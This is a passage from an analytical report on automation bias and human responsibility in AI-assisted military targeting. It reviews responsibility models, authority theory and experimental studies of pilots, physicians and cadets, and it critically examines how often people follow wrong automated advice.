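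Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that finds and classifies targets by itself but fires only if a human authorizes it. Although a human makes the final decision, the human share falls below 20% if the human behaves optimally and the weapon is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from lookalikes. The share is the same if the weapon instead fires unless a human stops it, because the model ignores time pressure.

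#### Two experiments with rectangles

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on 60 students, who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item was a rectangle on a screen. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so participants could not be certain which items were defective. A red or green light showed the system's verdict. Participants then accepted or rejected the item and learned whether they were right. Each participant judged 100 items with each of two systems.

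One system was right 69% of the time and the other 87%. For half the students, the lengths overlapped so much that a perfect guesser without the light would also be right 69% of the time. For the other half, the figure was 87%.

| Participant's accuracy alone | System's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
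| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The predictions assume that people make the best possible use of the light. The predictions were close except when a weaker participant had a stronger system. Those participants kept nearly four times the share they should have, and would have scored better by following the light and ignoring the rectangles. Douer and Meyer conclude that these participants overestimated their own ability.

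In the second experiment, 30 other students all had the harder rectangles. Both systems were as good at telling items apart as the better system in the first experiment, but one had a different threshold. It missed almost no defects but showed a red light for 65% of the good items. The predicted human share with this system was 73%, and the measured share was 85%. With the ordinary threshold, the predicted share was 12% and the measured share was 43%, a gap similar to the earlier one. A targeting system that flags every truck that might be a launcher could likewise leave more of the decision to the officer than an equally capable system with a stricter threshold.

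The predicted and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98 across the six conditions, so the model ranks the conditions well. But a correlation can be high even when some predictions are far too low, as two were here. The gap also occurred in the situation most like a strong AI system advising a person with poor evidence. We can't safely conclude that officers will resist such a system too, because the participants were students judging rectangles with immediate feedback, which an officer who orders a strike may never get.

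#### Agreement without any advice

The human share has the same weakness as the agreement fraction. Suppose an officer and a system watch the same trucks, half of which are launchers, but the officer has the system's recommendations switched off. Each classifies 94.7% of the trucks correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They still agree 90% of the time because both are usually right, so the human share is again 0.47.

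Another officer has no footage and follows the screen nine times in ten, otherwise doing the opposite for reasons unrelated to the truck. The agreement is 90% and the human share is 0.47. If the screen changes from "truck" to "launcher", this officer's probability of ordering a strike rises from 10% to 90%. The same change has no effect on the probability for the officer who never looked at the screen.

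No calculation from a log of recommendations and orders can distinguish these two officers, because their logs have the same statistics. Douer and Meyer relate their measure to Theil's uncertainty coefficient, which describes how strongly two variables are associated. For one person and one output, the human share is one minus that coefficient. An association can come from influence or from shared facts, and determining which requires an experiment.

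Douer and Meyer's rectangle experiment provides a better measure. From the participants' choices, the researchers worked out how long a rectangle had to be before a person rejected it, once for items with a red light and once for items with a green one. The two cutoffs are the same for someone who ignores the light, however often the person and the light agree. For the weaker participants with the stronger system, the cutoffs were 2.0 standard deviations apart, while the best strategy would have put them 3.9 apart. The light therefore influenced these participants about half as much as it should have. The comparison works because it holds the facts constant and varies only the advice. Researchers could do the same with trucks by showing officers the same footage under different labels.

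A single strike is harder to assess, because one event has no frequencies from which to compute entropy. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) suggest comparing what the person should have believed from their own information alone, from the system's alone, and from both. If launchers and ordinary trucks are equally common, and the officer's footage suggests a 40% chance of a launcher while independent evidence from the system suggests 90%, the two together imply about 86%. That is much closer to the system's figure, so the human share of the information is small. This comparison shows how a rational officer would have weighed the evidence, but not whether this officer did so or what they would have ordered without the system.

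### Formal and real authority

Economists studied the difference between approving and deciding long before AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But a boss who knows little about the options will "rubber-stamp" the subordinate's proposal, because any alternative the boss picked might be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

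In their model, the boss learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed boss picks their own favorite, which may match the subordinate's proposal. An uninformed boss accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, and does nothing if there is no proposal. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e.

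The opening case fits this model. Suppose the system always has a proposal, so e is 1, and the officer has time to study 90 of its 100 proposals. The officer agrees with 80, overrules 10, and approves the 10 they had no time to study. The approval rate is 90%, and the system has real authority over 10% of the decisions.

Now suppose the pace doubles and the officer can study only 50. If they agree with the same proportion as before, they approve about 44 of those and rubber-stamp the other 50. The system's real authority rises from 10% to 50%, but the approval rate rises only from 90% to 94%, so a headquarters that watched only the approval rate would hardly notice the change.

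Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgent decisions and a large number of subordinates among the things that shift real authority downward. A targeting cell that aims for 1,000 decisions an hour with 20 people has at least the first two. In their theory, authority can shift even when the boss is rational, so an AI system can gain a great deal of real authority without automation bias.

The comparison is limited because the paper is theoretical, with no measurements, and because its subordinates have interests of their own, such as a better career, which software lacks. However, the people who set a system's thresholds may have different priorities from the officer's, which could have a similar effect. In both cases, formal authority can stay the same while real authority moves. The permission graph records the officer's formal authority over twelve batteries, but there is no number for how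 much real authority the system has over them.

### Expected and worst-case reach

A system's expected reach has to combine its influence on recipients with their tasking authority. Each recipient's contribution is the change in the probability of an order times the number of units that person may task with that order. The expected reach is the sum of these contributions, counting shared units once.

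Suppose a system recommends moving all twelve batteries tonight. The first officer would order the move 80% of the time without the advice and 90% of the time with it. The advice changes the probability of the order by 0.10, so its expected reach is 0.10 × 12 = 1.2. If the recommendation needed only one battery, the expected reach would be 0.1. Advice that makes an order less likely also counts, so the calculation uses the absolute value of the change.

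A second officer may task eight batteries, four of which are also among the first officer's twelve. The advice raises the probability that the second officer orders the move by 0.25. Adding the two officers' figures would give 1.2 + 2.0 = 3.2 batteries, but this counts the four shared batteries twice. If the officers decide independently, the probability that the advice sways at least one of them, and so changes a shared battery's orders, is 1 − (0.90 × 0.75) = 0.325.

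| Who may task the batteries | Batteries | Change in probability | Expected reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer only | 8 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Second officer only | 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Either officer | 4 | 0.325 | 1.3 |
| Total | 16 | | 3.1 |

The officers may not decide independently, since they read the same recommendation and may talk to each other. The probability for a shared battery could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35, and the total from 2.8 to 3.2.

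An analyst without authority to task units adds none to the sum, but both the analyst and the shared map may still influence the commander. An experiment that changes the system's output and records the commander's final order captures this indirect influence, but one that shows the commander only the recommendation would miss it.

Worst-case reach is the number of units the system would affect if every recipient followed its recommendations. Setting each change in probability to 1 and counting the units, again without duplicates, gives 16 batteries for the two officers. An attack graph with an edge to every recipient who has tasking authority would produce nearly the same figure. Worst-case reach requires no experiment and sets an upper limit on the damage from one bad recommendation. But like the graph, it does not measure how readily the officers follow advice.

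Expected reach has the opposite fault, since it can be the same for a rare disaster as for a frequent but minor problem. Suppose a battery commander has three launchers, and the advice changes the probability of an order by 0.5. A corps commander has 150 launchers, and the advice changes the probability by 0.01. The expected reach is 1.5 launchers in both cases, but the worst case is three launchers for the battery commander and 150 for the corps commander. A headquarters should therefore report both the expected reach and the worst case.

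The expected reach and the worst case do not show how likely the worst case is. If one officer controls twelve batteries and the advice has a 10% chance of changing the order, the expected reach is 1.2 batteries, the worst case is twelve, and there is a 10% chance that all twelve get a changed order at once. If twelve officers control one battery each, with the same probability of a changed order, the expected reach and the worst case are the same. But the chance that all twelve orders change is one in a trillion if the officers decide independently, and could be as high as 10% if they all trust the same faulty map.

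## How often do people follow automated advice that is wrong?

Civilian researchers have measured this since the early 1990s. People acted on wrong automated advice between about a quarter of the time and every time, depending on the experiment. Most of the classic studies took place in flight simulators, with automation that is primitive by current standards. But like an officer using Maven, the pilots had a recommendation on a screen, other evidence they could check, and the authority to decide.

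### Pilots and students in the 1990s

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave professional pilots a simulated engine emergency with conflicting signs. An electronic checklist that read the aircraft's sensors recommended shutting down one engine. The ordinary instruments showed that this engine was recovering and that the other had worse damage. Of the pilots with the electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper one. The electronic checklist therefore raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points. Pilots who had it also discussed less information before they decided.

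In a second simulator study, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues showed about two dozen airline pilots a false message that an engine was on fire. Every other fire indicator stayed normal. All the pilots shut the engine down, although they said afterward that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. When asked what they had seen, 67% recalled at least one confirming sign that the simulator had never shown. If a headquarters relies on interviews to learn why officers approved a strike, the officers could likewise recall evidence they never saw.

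In a laboratory experiment reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students do a simplified flying task that involved watching several gauges. Half also had an automated aid that reported events on the gauges and said what to do. The researchers told the students that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right. When the aid gave a directive that contradicted the gauges, the students followed it about 65% of the time. When the aid failed to report an event, they missed it about 41% of the time. Students without the aid missed only 3% of the same events, so the aid caused nearly all of these errors.

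Wrong advice may do more harm when it tells people what to do than when it only describes the situation, but the evidence is weak. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in icing conditions. One group had a display that reported where the ice was, another had a display that told them what to do about it, and a third had neither. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, both groups with displays did worse than the group without one, and the pilots who received commands did worst. A follow-up experiment with an icing aid did not reproduce the difference between the two displays, which weakens the case for preferring alerts to recommendations.

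Doctors make similar mistakes. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) studied specialists who read mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas. When the software failed to mark a cancer, the specialists detected it 21% of the time, evidently because the absence of a mark reassured them. A group without the software detected 46% of the same cancers.

### Why people follow it

People save effort by accepting advice that is usually right instead of checking it, and they save more when the check is harder. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites experiments in which automation bias increased when the advice was harder to verify. By this account, an officer with a second drone over the truck should catch more wrong labels than one who would have to request a new satellite image.

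Studies conflict on whether trust in AI makes people more likely to follow its wrong advice. In the reasoning experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), a false AI label that certain patients were highly sensitive to a drug led most physicians to give those patients more doses. Neither the physicians' attitude to AI nor their view of its reliability made a difference. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted the wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. A survey of officers' trust in Maven would therefore be a poor guide to how often they follow it.

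People may also feel less responsible when an automated aid does part of the job. Individuals often try less hard in a group, and Mosier and Skitka suggested that people may treat an aid as another group member.

The attention account has the most striking experimental support. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers three jobs in a flight simulation: keeping a target centered, managing fuel, and catching engine faults that an automated system missed. The volunteers caught 82% of these faults when the system's reliability varied over time, but only 33% when it stayed constant. When catching faults was their only job, they caught nearly 100%, whether or not the reliability varied.

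In this account, busy people take attention away from whatever seems to need it least, which is often sensible. An aid that behaves the same way every day gives its user little reason to check it again. The later finding about verification qualifies this account, because some people in those experiments had only one task. Giving an officer no other tasks will help most when the evidence is easy to read, like a gauge.

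In some later experiments, people opened every reading they needed to see that a diagnosis was wrong and followed it anyway. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, treats this as a failure of attention too, since a person can look at a number without taking it in. So a log showing that an officer opened the drone footage does not prove that the officer used it.

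Some of the effect may have little to do with whether the advice comes from a machine. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by humans but told some of them that it came from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that wrong advice reduced the physicians' accuracy whether they believed it came from an AI or a human. An officer might follow a mistaken human analyst as readily as mistaken software, so replacing software with people would not necessarily reduce the number of wrong orders.

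### Physicians with current AI

The closest modern test is a 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

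The physicians offered flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians offered flawed recommendations were right in about 62% of the altered cases. Physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some probably didn't see the errors. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone.

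An earlier mammography experiment has the same limitation but found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI system had suggested a category for each image. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, rating 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

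In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each, recorded their answers, and then showed them a language model's answers with citations to medical sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answers. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of these cases (35%).

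Most of these reversals occurred when the physician thought that a citation supported the model's answer. Physicians abandoned a right answer in 15 of those 23 cases, compared with 2 of the 25 in which they saw no supporting citation. Part of the difference may arise because a physician who already finds an answer convincing is more likely to judge that its source supports it. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so they cannot tell how much of the difference the citations caused. Still, a recommendation to strike that links to an intercepted message may be harder to resist than one without a source, even if the message doesn't support it.

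Other professionals seem much less affected. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumor cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments. In 38 of those, or about 7% of all assessments, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one, which the study reports as automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of AI for lung pathology, reports harm from adopting a wrong AI answer in 12 observations, or 0.2%.

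These figures are low mostly because both studies divide by every assessment, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. By the same method, Chanda and colleagues' rate would be 2.3% (17 reversals in 736 decisions) instead of 35%. A low figure of this kind can mean that the AI rarely errs, but it does not show that people catch its errors.

Other studies found distrust of automated advice. In a study by Küper and colleagues, cited in the nurse study as a contrast to its own result, 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice and followed it more often when it was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 57 studies, ten of which described over-reliance or related biases. Others described clinicians who dismissed alerts, or whose trust fell sharply after they saw the system make an error.

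Fewer figures come from ordinary practice than from laboratories. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated readings of heart tracings, in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs. These were real patients, so concern about consequences does not by itself stop people from accepting a wrong reading.

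### A chatbot with the tempting answer

Shaw and Nave's experiments are the largest of the recent ones, and they include people who worked without AI. In the first, 359 participants answered seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. One group worked alone. The other could consult a chatbot the researchers secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

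When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This figure is the most likely to be quoted, but it overstates the chatbot's influence because people working alone also got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. With the faulty chatbot available, participants got 31.5% right, a drop of 14 percentage points.

Participants opened the chatbot on only about 53% of the puzzles for which its advice was wrong. If the chatbot affected only the people who opened it, the wrong advice caused a net 27 extra mistakes for every 100 puzzles on which someone consulted it. That is still a large influence, but about a third of what the rate at which people followed the advice suggests. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence rating to 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

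### Are the new rates like the old ones?

| Study | Mistake | With wrong or missing advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues, 1992 | Pilots shut down the wrong engine | 75% | 25% with a paper checklist |
| Mosier and colleagues, 1998 | Pilots obeyed a false fire warning | 100% | None |
| Skitka and colleagues, 1999 | Students obeyed a wrong directive | 65% | None |
| Skitka and colleagues, 1999 | Students missed an unreported event | 41% | 3% without the aid |
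| Alberdi and colleagues, 2004 | Specialists missed an unmarked cancer | 79% | 54% without the software |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists misread a mammogram | 55–80%, by experience | 18–20% with right advice |
| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians gave up a right answer | 35% | Their own first answer |
| Shaw and Nave | Participants got a puzzle wrong | 69% | 54% without AI |

People followed wrong advice at similar rates in the two studies. Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers about 80% of the time when they asked for them, and the students in the 1999 study obeyed wrong directives about 65% of the time. A more fluent system and three decades of experience with computers have not obviously changed how people respond.

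The increase in mistakes over an unaided group varies more, from 14 percentage points for the puzzles to 50 for the engine. The tasks differ so much that these figures are weak evidence of any change over time. The 1999 students could read the right answer off a gauge, and almost nobody in the unaided group missed an event. About half the participants got Shaw and Nave's puzzles wrong without any help, so the chatbot had less room to add mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that language models make people more credulous than older software did, but this remains untested.

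### What lowers the rate

The best-measured remedy is to have people make their own judgment before they see the advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to three groups. Each participant read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group recorded an answer before seeing an AI recommendation, one saw the recommendation first, and one had no AI. Half the recommendations were misleading.

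Participants who saw the recommendation first copied misleading ones completely 46.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for those who judged first. On these scenarios, the judge-first group was 53.5% accurate and the recommendation-first group 37.3%. The judge-first group's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the group without AI. When the advice was right, the two AI groups scored about the same (65.2% and 66.2%), although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy from judging first.

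Only part of the 25.8% is influence. People who judged first went from a right answer to a wrong one in only 10.3% of the misleading cases, so most of the copying came from people who were already wrong. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also judged first, but they gave up 35% of their right answers when the model disagreed. Judging first reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and it takes time that a targeting cell may not want to spend.

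People sometimes make fewer errors with automated advice when they are accountable for their decisions. In a follow-up to their 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not held accountable. Holding students accountable for other things, such as speed, did not reduce errors. In the 1998 cockpit study, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no clear effect, but pilots who already felt accountable missed fewer events. An army that holds its officers to 1,000 decisions an hour makes them accountable for speed, which may not reduce their errors.

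Shaw and Nave tested money and feedback together. Participants who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned at once whether they were right, rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they had asked for, against 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. Pay and feedback mostly made people better at the puzzles. Unaided accuracy rose from 42.4% to 64.2%, while accuracy with the faulty chatbot available rose only from 30.7% to 45.5%. The gap grew from about 12 points to 19. The unaided figures rest on one puzzle per person, so this increase may be chance, but there is no sign that the wrong advice did less damage.

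People are also more careful if they experienced failures in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave some of their 24 participants wrong diagnoses from an aid while training them to run a simulated plant. Those participants later checked more of the readings before accepting a diagnosis. With so few people, the study is better evidence about checking than about mistakes. In a similar task with 45 people, however, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) found that participants who had trained with automation that failed to detect faults were still very likely to follow it when it later misdiagnosed one. An officer who has seen Maven miss launchers may therefore be no better prepared when it labels a timber truck as a launcher.

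Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that experts show it as well as novices. Later evidence supports this if "prevent" means eliminate. The physicians in Pakistan had just taken a course on evaluating AI output, and wrong advice still worsened their diagnoses, though the course may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. But procedure and experience can still help. Yan cut complete copying by 21 points by changing the order of two steps, without any training. When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones.

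According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the effect.

More time may not help much either, at least for a person with only one task. Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. When these participants asked for advice and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3% of the time, about the same as the 74.6% among people with no limit. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, bad reversals happened about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, though the resulting errors were larger under pressure. In a targeting cell, everything else the officer has to watch may be a greater danger than the limit of 72 seconds per decision.

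### Why no single rate can be carried over

An analyst could use these studies to defend almost any single rate between 10% and 100% for a headquarters. The participants were mostly students, pilots and physicians, and the studies do not establish that officers behave the same way. Many of the rates are imprecise even for the people tested. Each pilot in the 1998 study received one false fire warning, and each physician in Pakistan saw at most three altered recommendations. The 35% from Chanda and colleagues is based on 48 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 49%.

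The wrong advice was also unusually common, making up half of the recommendations in Yan's experiment and 30% of the mammography suggestions after the first ten. Researchers make errors frequent because studying rare ones would require far more participants. But someone who sees an error in every second recommendation may well become suspicious, whereas an officer may see hundreds of correct labels before a wrong one. If the 1993 result carries over, each error would be harder to catch in a more consistent system. People could then follow a good system's wrong advice more often than they did in the laboratory, even though that system would cause fewer mistakes overall.

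Suppose a headquarters tested one officer with six wrong recommendations and the officer followed three. The best estimate of how often the officer follows wrong recommendations would be 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 88%. Narrowing that range to between 40% and 60% would take about 100 wrong recommendations. Even then, the headquarters would need to know how the officer performs without the recommendations, and many of these studies didn't measure that.

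## Do soldiers and officers behave the same way?

The evidence so far suggests that military personnel behave only partly like other people who use automated advice. In simulated targeting tasks, wrong advice led people into mistakes, as it did in cockpits and clinics. But cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians did, and Israeli military personnel approved strikes less readily when the information came from software instead of human analysts. Some researchers now argue that fears of automation bias in targeting go beyond the evidence. They have a point, but the Israeli result is about which source people prefer, and an officer who prefers human analysts can still fail to notice when the software is wrong.

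### Targeting simulations

In 1990, Crocoll and Coury had people identify aircraft and decide whether to shoot in a simulated air-defense task. An automated aid showed some participants only the aircraft's identity, others a recommendation to fire or hold fire, and a third group both. All three kinds of help were useful when correct. When the aid was wrong, the recommendations did more harm than the identity alone.

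Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a task closer to a targeting cell's work. Their 18 participants chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target, under time pressure and while doing a second task. One version of the aid only presented relevant information. The others recommended engagements, and the most directive one gave a single best choice.

Participants chose correctly 89% of the time without the aid and 70% of the time when it gave wrong advice, so the wrong advice added a net 19 mistakes per 100 decisions. Participants may have followed the wrong advice in as many as 30% of those decisions, or in fewer if some rejected the aid's choice and then made a different mistake.

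The aid's mistakes reduced people's accuracy most when it was usually reliable and named a specific choice. When the aid was less reliable, the version that only gave information also made people less accurate. The study of pilots in icing conditions weakly supported the idea that commands do more harm than descriptions, and these two studies strengthen the case somewhat. For Maven, they suggest that officers may find a wrong pairing of launcher and target harder to resist than a wrong yellow box, at least once they have come to rely on the software. Rovira and colleagues advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to give users information instead, or tools for inspecting the raw data.

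In 2004, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, reported automation bias in a related task. Operators had to redirect Tomahawk missiles in flight to new targets, and software recommended which missile to use.

None of these studies compared soldiers with civilians on the same task, so they can't show whether military training makes a difference. They were also small, and the software they used was much simpler than a current targeting system.

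### Friendly or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a far larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wing, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail.

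After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten airplanes, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. The participant gave a first answer, saw a recommendation, and could then change the answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomized whether the recommendation was right. In one of the nine conditions, participants got no recommendation and no chance to revise.

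Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall with a person's background in it, which they measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. Someone who knows nothing about AI may distrust it. Someone who knows a little may feel they understand it without knowing where it fails, and someone who knows a lot should have a better idea of when to check it. The results fitted this pattern. People with the least background were slightly averse to the algorithm, those with somewhat more showed automation bias, and the bias leveled off among those with the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and what they were told about the source's testing.

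If the pattern holds in armies, a short introduction to AI could make some officers more prone to automation bias. The evidence is indirect, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in background and did not train anyone. Their measure also relied mostly on experience and familiarity, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions on AI correctly.

They defended using civilians by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify airplanes, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. Three years later, the same experiment at West Point gave a reason to think they might.

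### Cadets against civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the airplane task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis of wrong advice covers only the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the airplane to work out the answer.

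The study reports two pairs of figures for how often people switched to the AI's wrong answer. One is 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians, and the other is 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The pairs differ because they use different denominators.

| What the figure counts | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to wrong AI advice ÷ all easy rounds in the table | 20/516 = 3.9% | 143/1,592 = 9.0% |
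| Switches to wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Right AI advice "rejected" ÷ all easy rounds in the table | 229/516 = 44.4% | 718/1,592 = 45.1% |

The 516 appears to be the number of easy rounds in which a cadet got advice from the AI. The cadets played 1,180 easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so the expected number is about 524. As in the two pathology studies, the denominator includes rounds in which the AI was right, which make up about half of the total here. Dividing the 20 switches by half of 516 gives 7.8%, close to the 8.3% that Kahn and colleagues got from a regression on only the wrong-advice rounds, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

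An estimate of influence should therefore use the 8.3%. Multiplying the 3.9% by the number of wrong recommendations a headquarters expects would give less than half the right answer.

However, the 8.3% counts only cadets who changed their answer, so it is not a following rate. It leaves out those who had already made the same mistake as the AI. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the airplanes correctly. If their first answers in the easy rounds were equally accurate, they ended up with the AI's wrong answer about 31% of the time, mostly through their own errors. On the same assumption, they gave up about 11% of their correct first answers. The dermatology physicians gave up 35% of theirs, but on a very different task.

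The cadets' rate is also imprecise, because it is based on about 20 switches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1%, compared with 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians. These ranges don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

#### The 44% figure for aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that military education may reduce automation bias without making people more willing to accept good advice. If so, a headquarters that trained its officers to resist bad recommendations might still lose the benefit of good ones.

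But the figure almost certainly includes people who already agreed with the AI. The advice was right in about 258 of the 516 rounds, and the table lists 229 of those as rejections. A cadet choosing between two possible answers can reject right advice only by starting with the wrong answer and keeping it. The cadets would therefore have had to misidentify at least 89% of the airplanes in those rounds, when guessing would have misidentified only half. It is far more likely that the count covers every cadet who did not switch, including the many whose first answer already matched the advice.

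The civilian figure has the same problem, so the similarity between the two groups doesn't show that they were equally averse to the algorithm. A real aversion rate would be the number of rejections divided by the number of rounds in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the table doesn't separate those rounds. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI.

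#### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped, but acknowledge that their study can't prove it. All cadets learn about military technology and work with AI tools, and they expect to depend on such tools in combat. They were also warier of AI than the civilians were. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while more civilians agreed than disagreed.

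Other explanations are possible. The cadets were 72% male and attended one selective American academy, while the civilians were 43% male and lived in nine countries. The surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots came into wide use in between. That delay could matter a good deal, even though Kahn and colleagues argue that it doesn't because recognizing an airplane takes no knowledge of technology. In Horowitz and Kahn's theory, experience with AI changes how much people rely on it.

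The cadets were also much better at the task. Civilians identified only 52% of the airplanes correctly in practice, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, even from a source of unknown quality, so it seems harsh to call that bias. A gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores. But each score is based on only five airplanes and is a noisy measure of skill, so the adjustment may have accounted for only part of the difference in skill.

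A person's background in AI did not predict mistakes in this regression either. This is weak evidence against AI education as the explanation, because a model that fits a steady trend could miss a curve that rises and then falls, as Horowitz and Kahn propose.

Cadets responded similarly to AI and human advice. On average, they switched 6.5% of the time for the AI and 6.1% for the human analyst, a difference that could easily be chance. These averages are about half the overall switching rates in the study's summary statistics, so they are useful mainly for comparing conditions. The description of the source mattered more. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when they read that the source had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing.

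Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In real life, a well-tested system is usually more accurate, so the cadets' habit is sensible. But in the experiment the "extensively tested" source was wrong just as often as the other, and the description still made cadets more willing to change their answers. If a headquarters tells its officers that a system has passed thorough tests, they may follow it more readily in conditions the tests never covered.

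The cadets' result does not extend to omission errors, such as missing an enemy airplane because an aid failed to flag it. The experiment can't show whether people make these errors because the participants who got no recommendation couldn't revise their answers. Cadets are also not yet officers, and Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and with mid-career and senior officers.

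### A replica of a targeting system

The largest experimental study of military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. The researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of a real AI system for military targeting and used the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2026, in *AI for Military Support*), they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" and no support for the widespread fear of automation bias.

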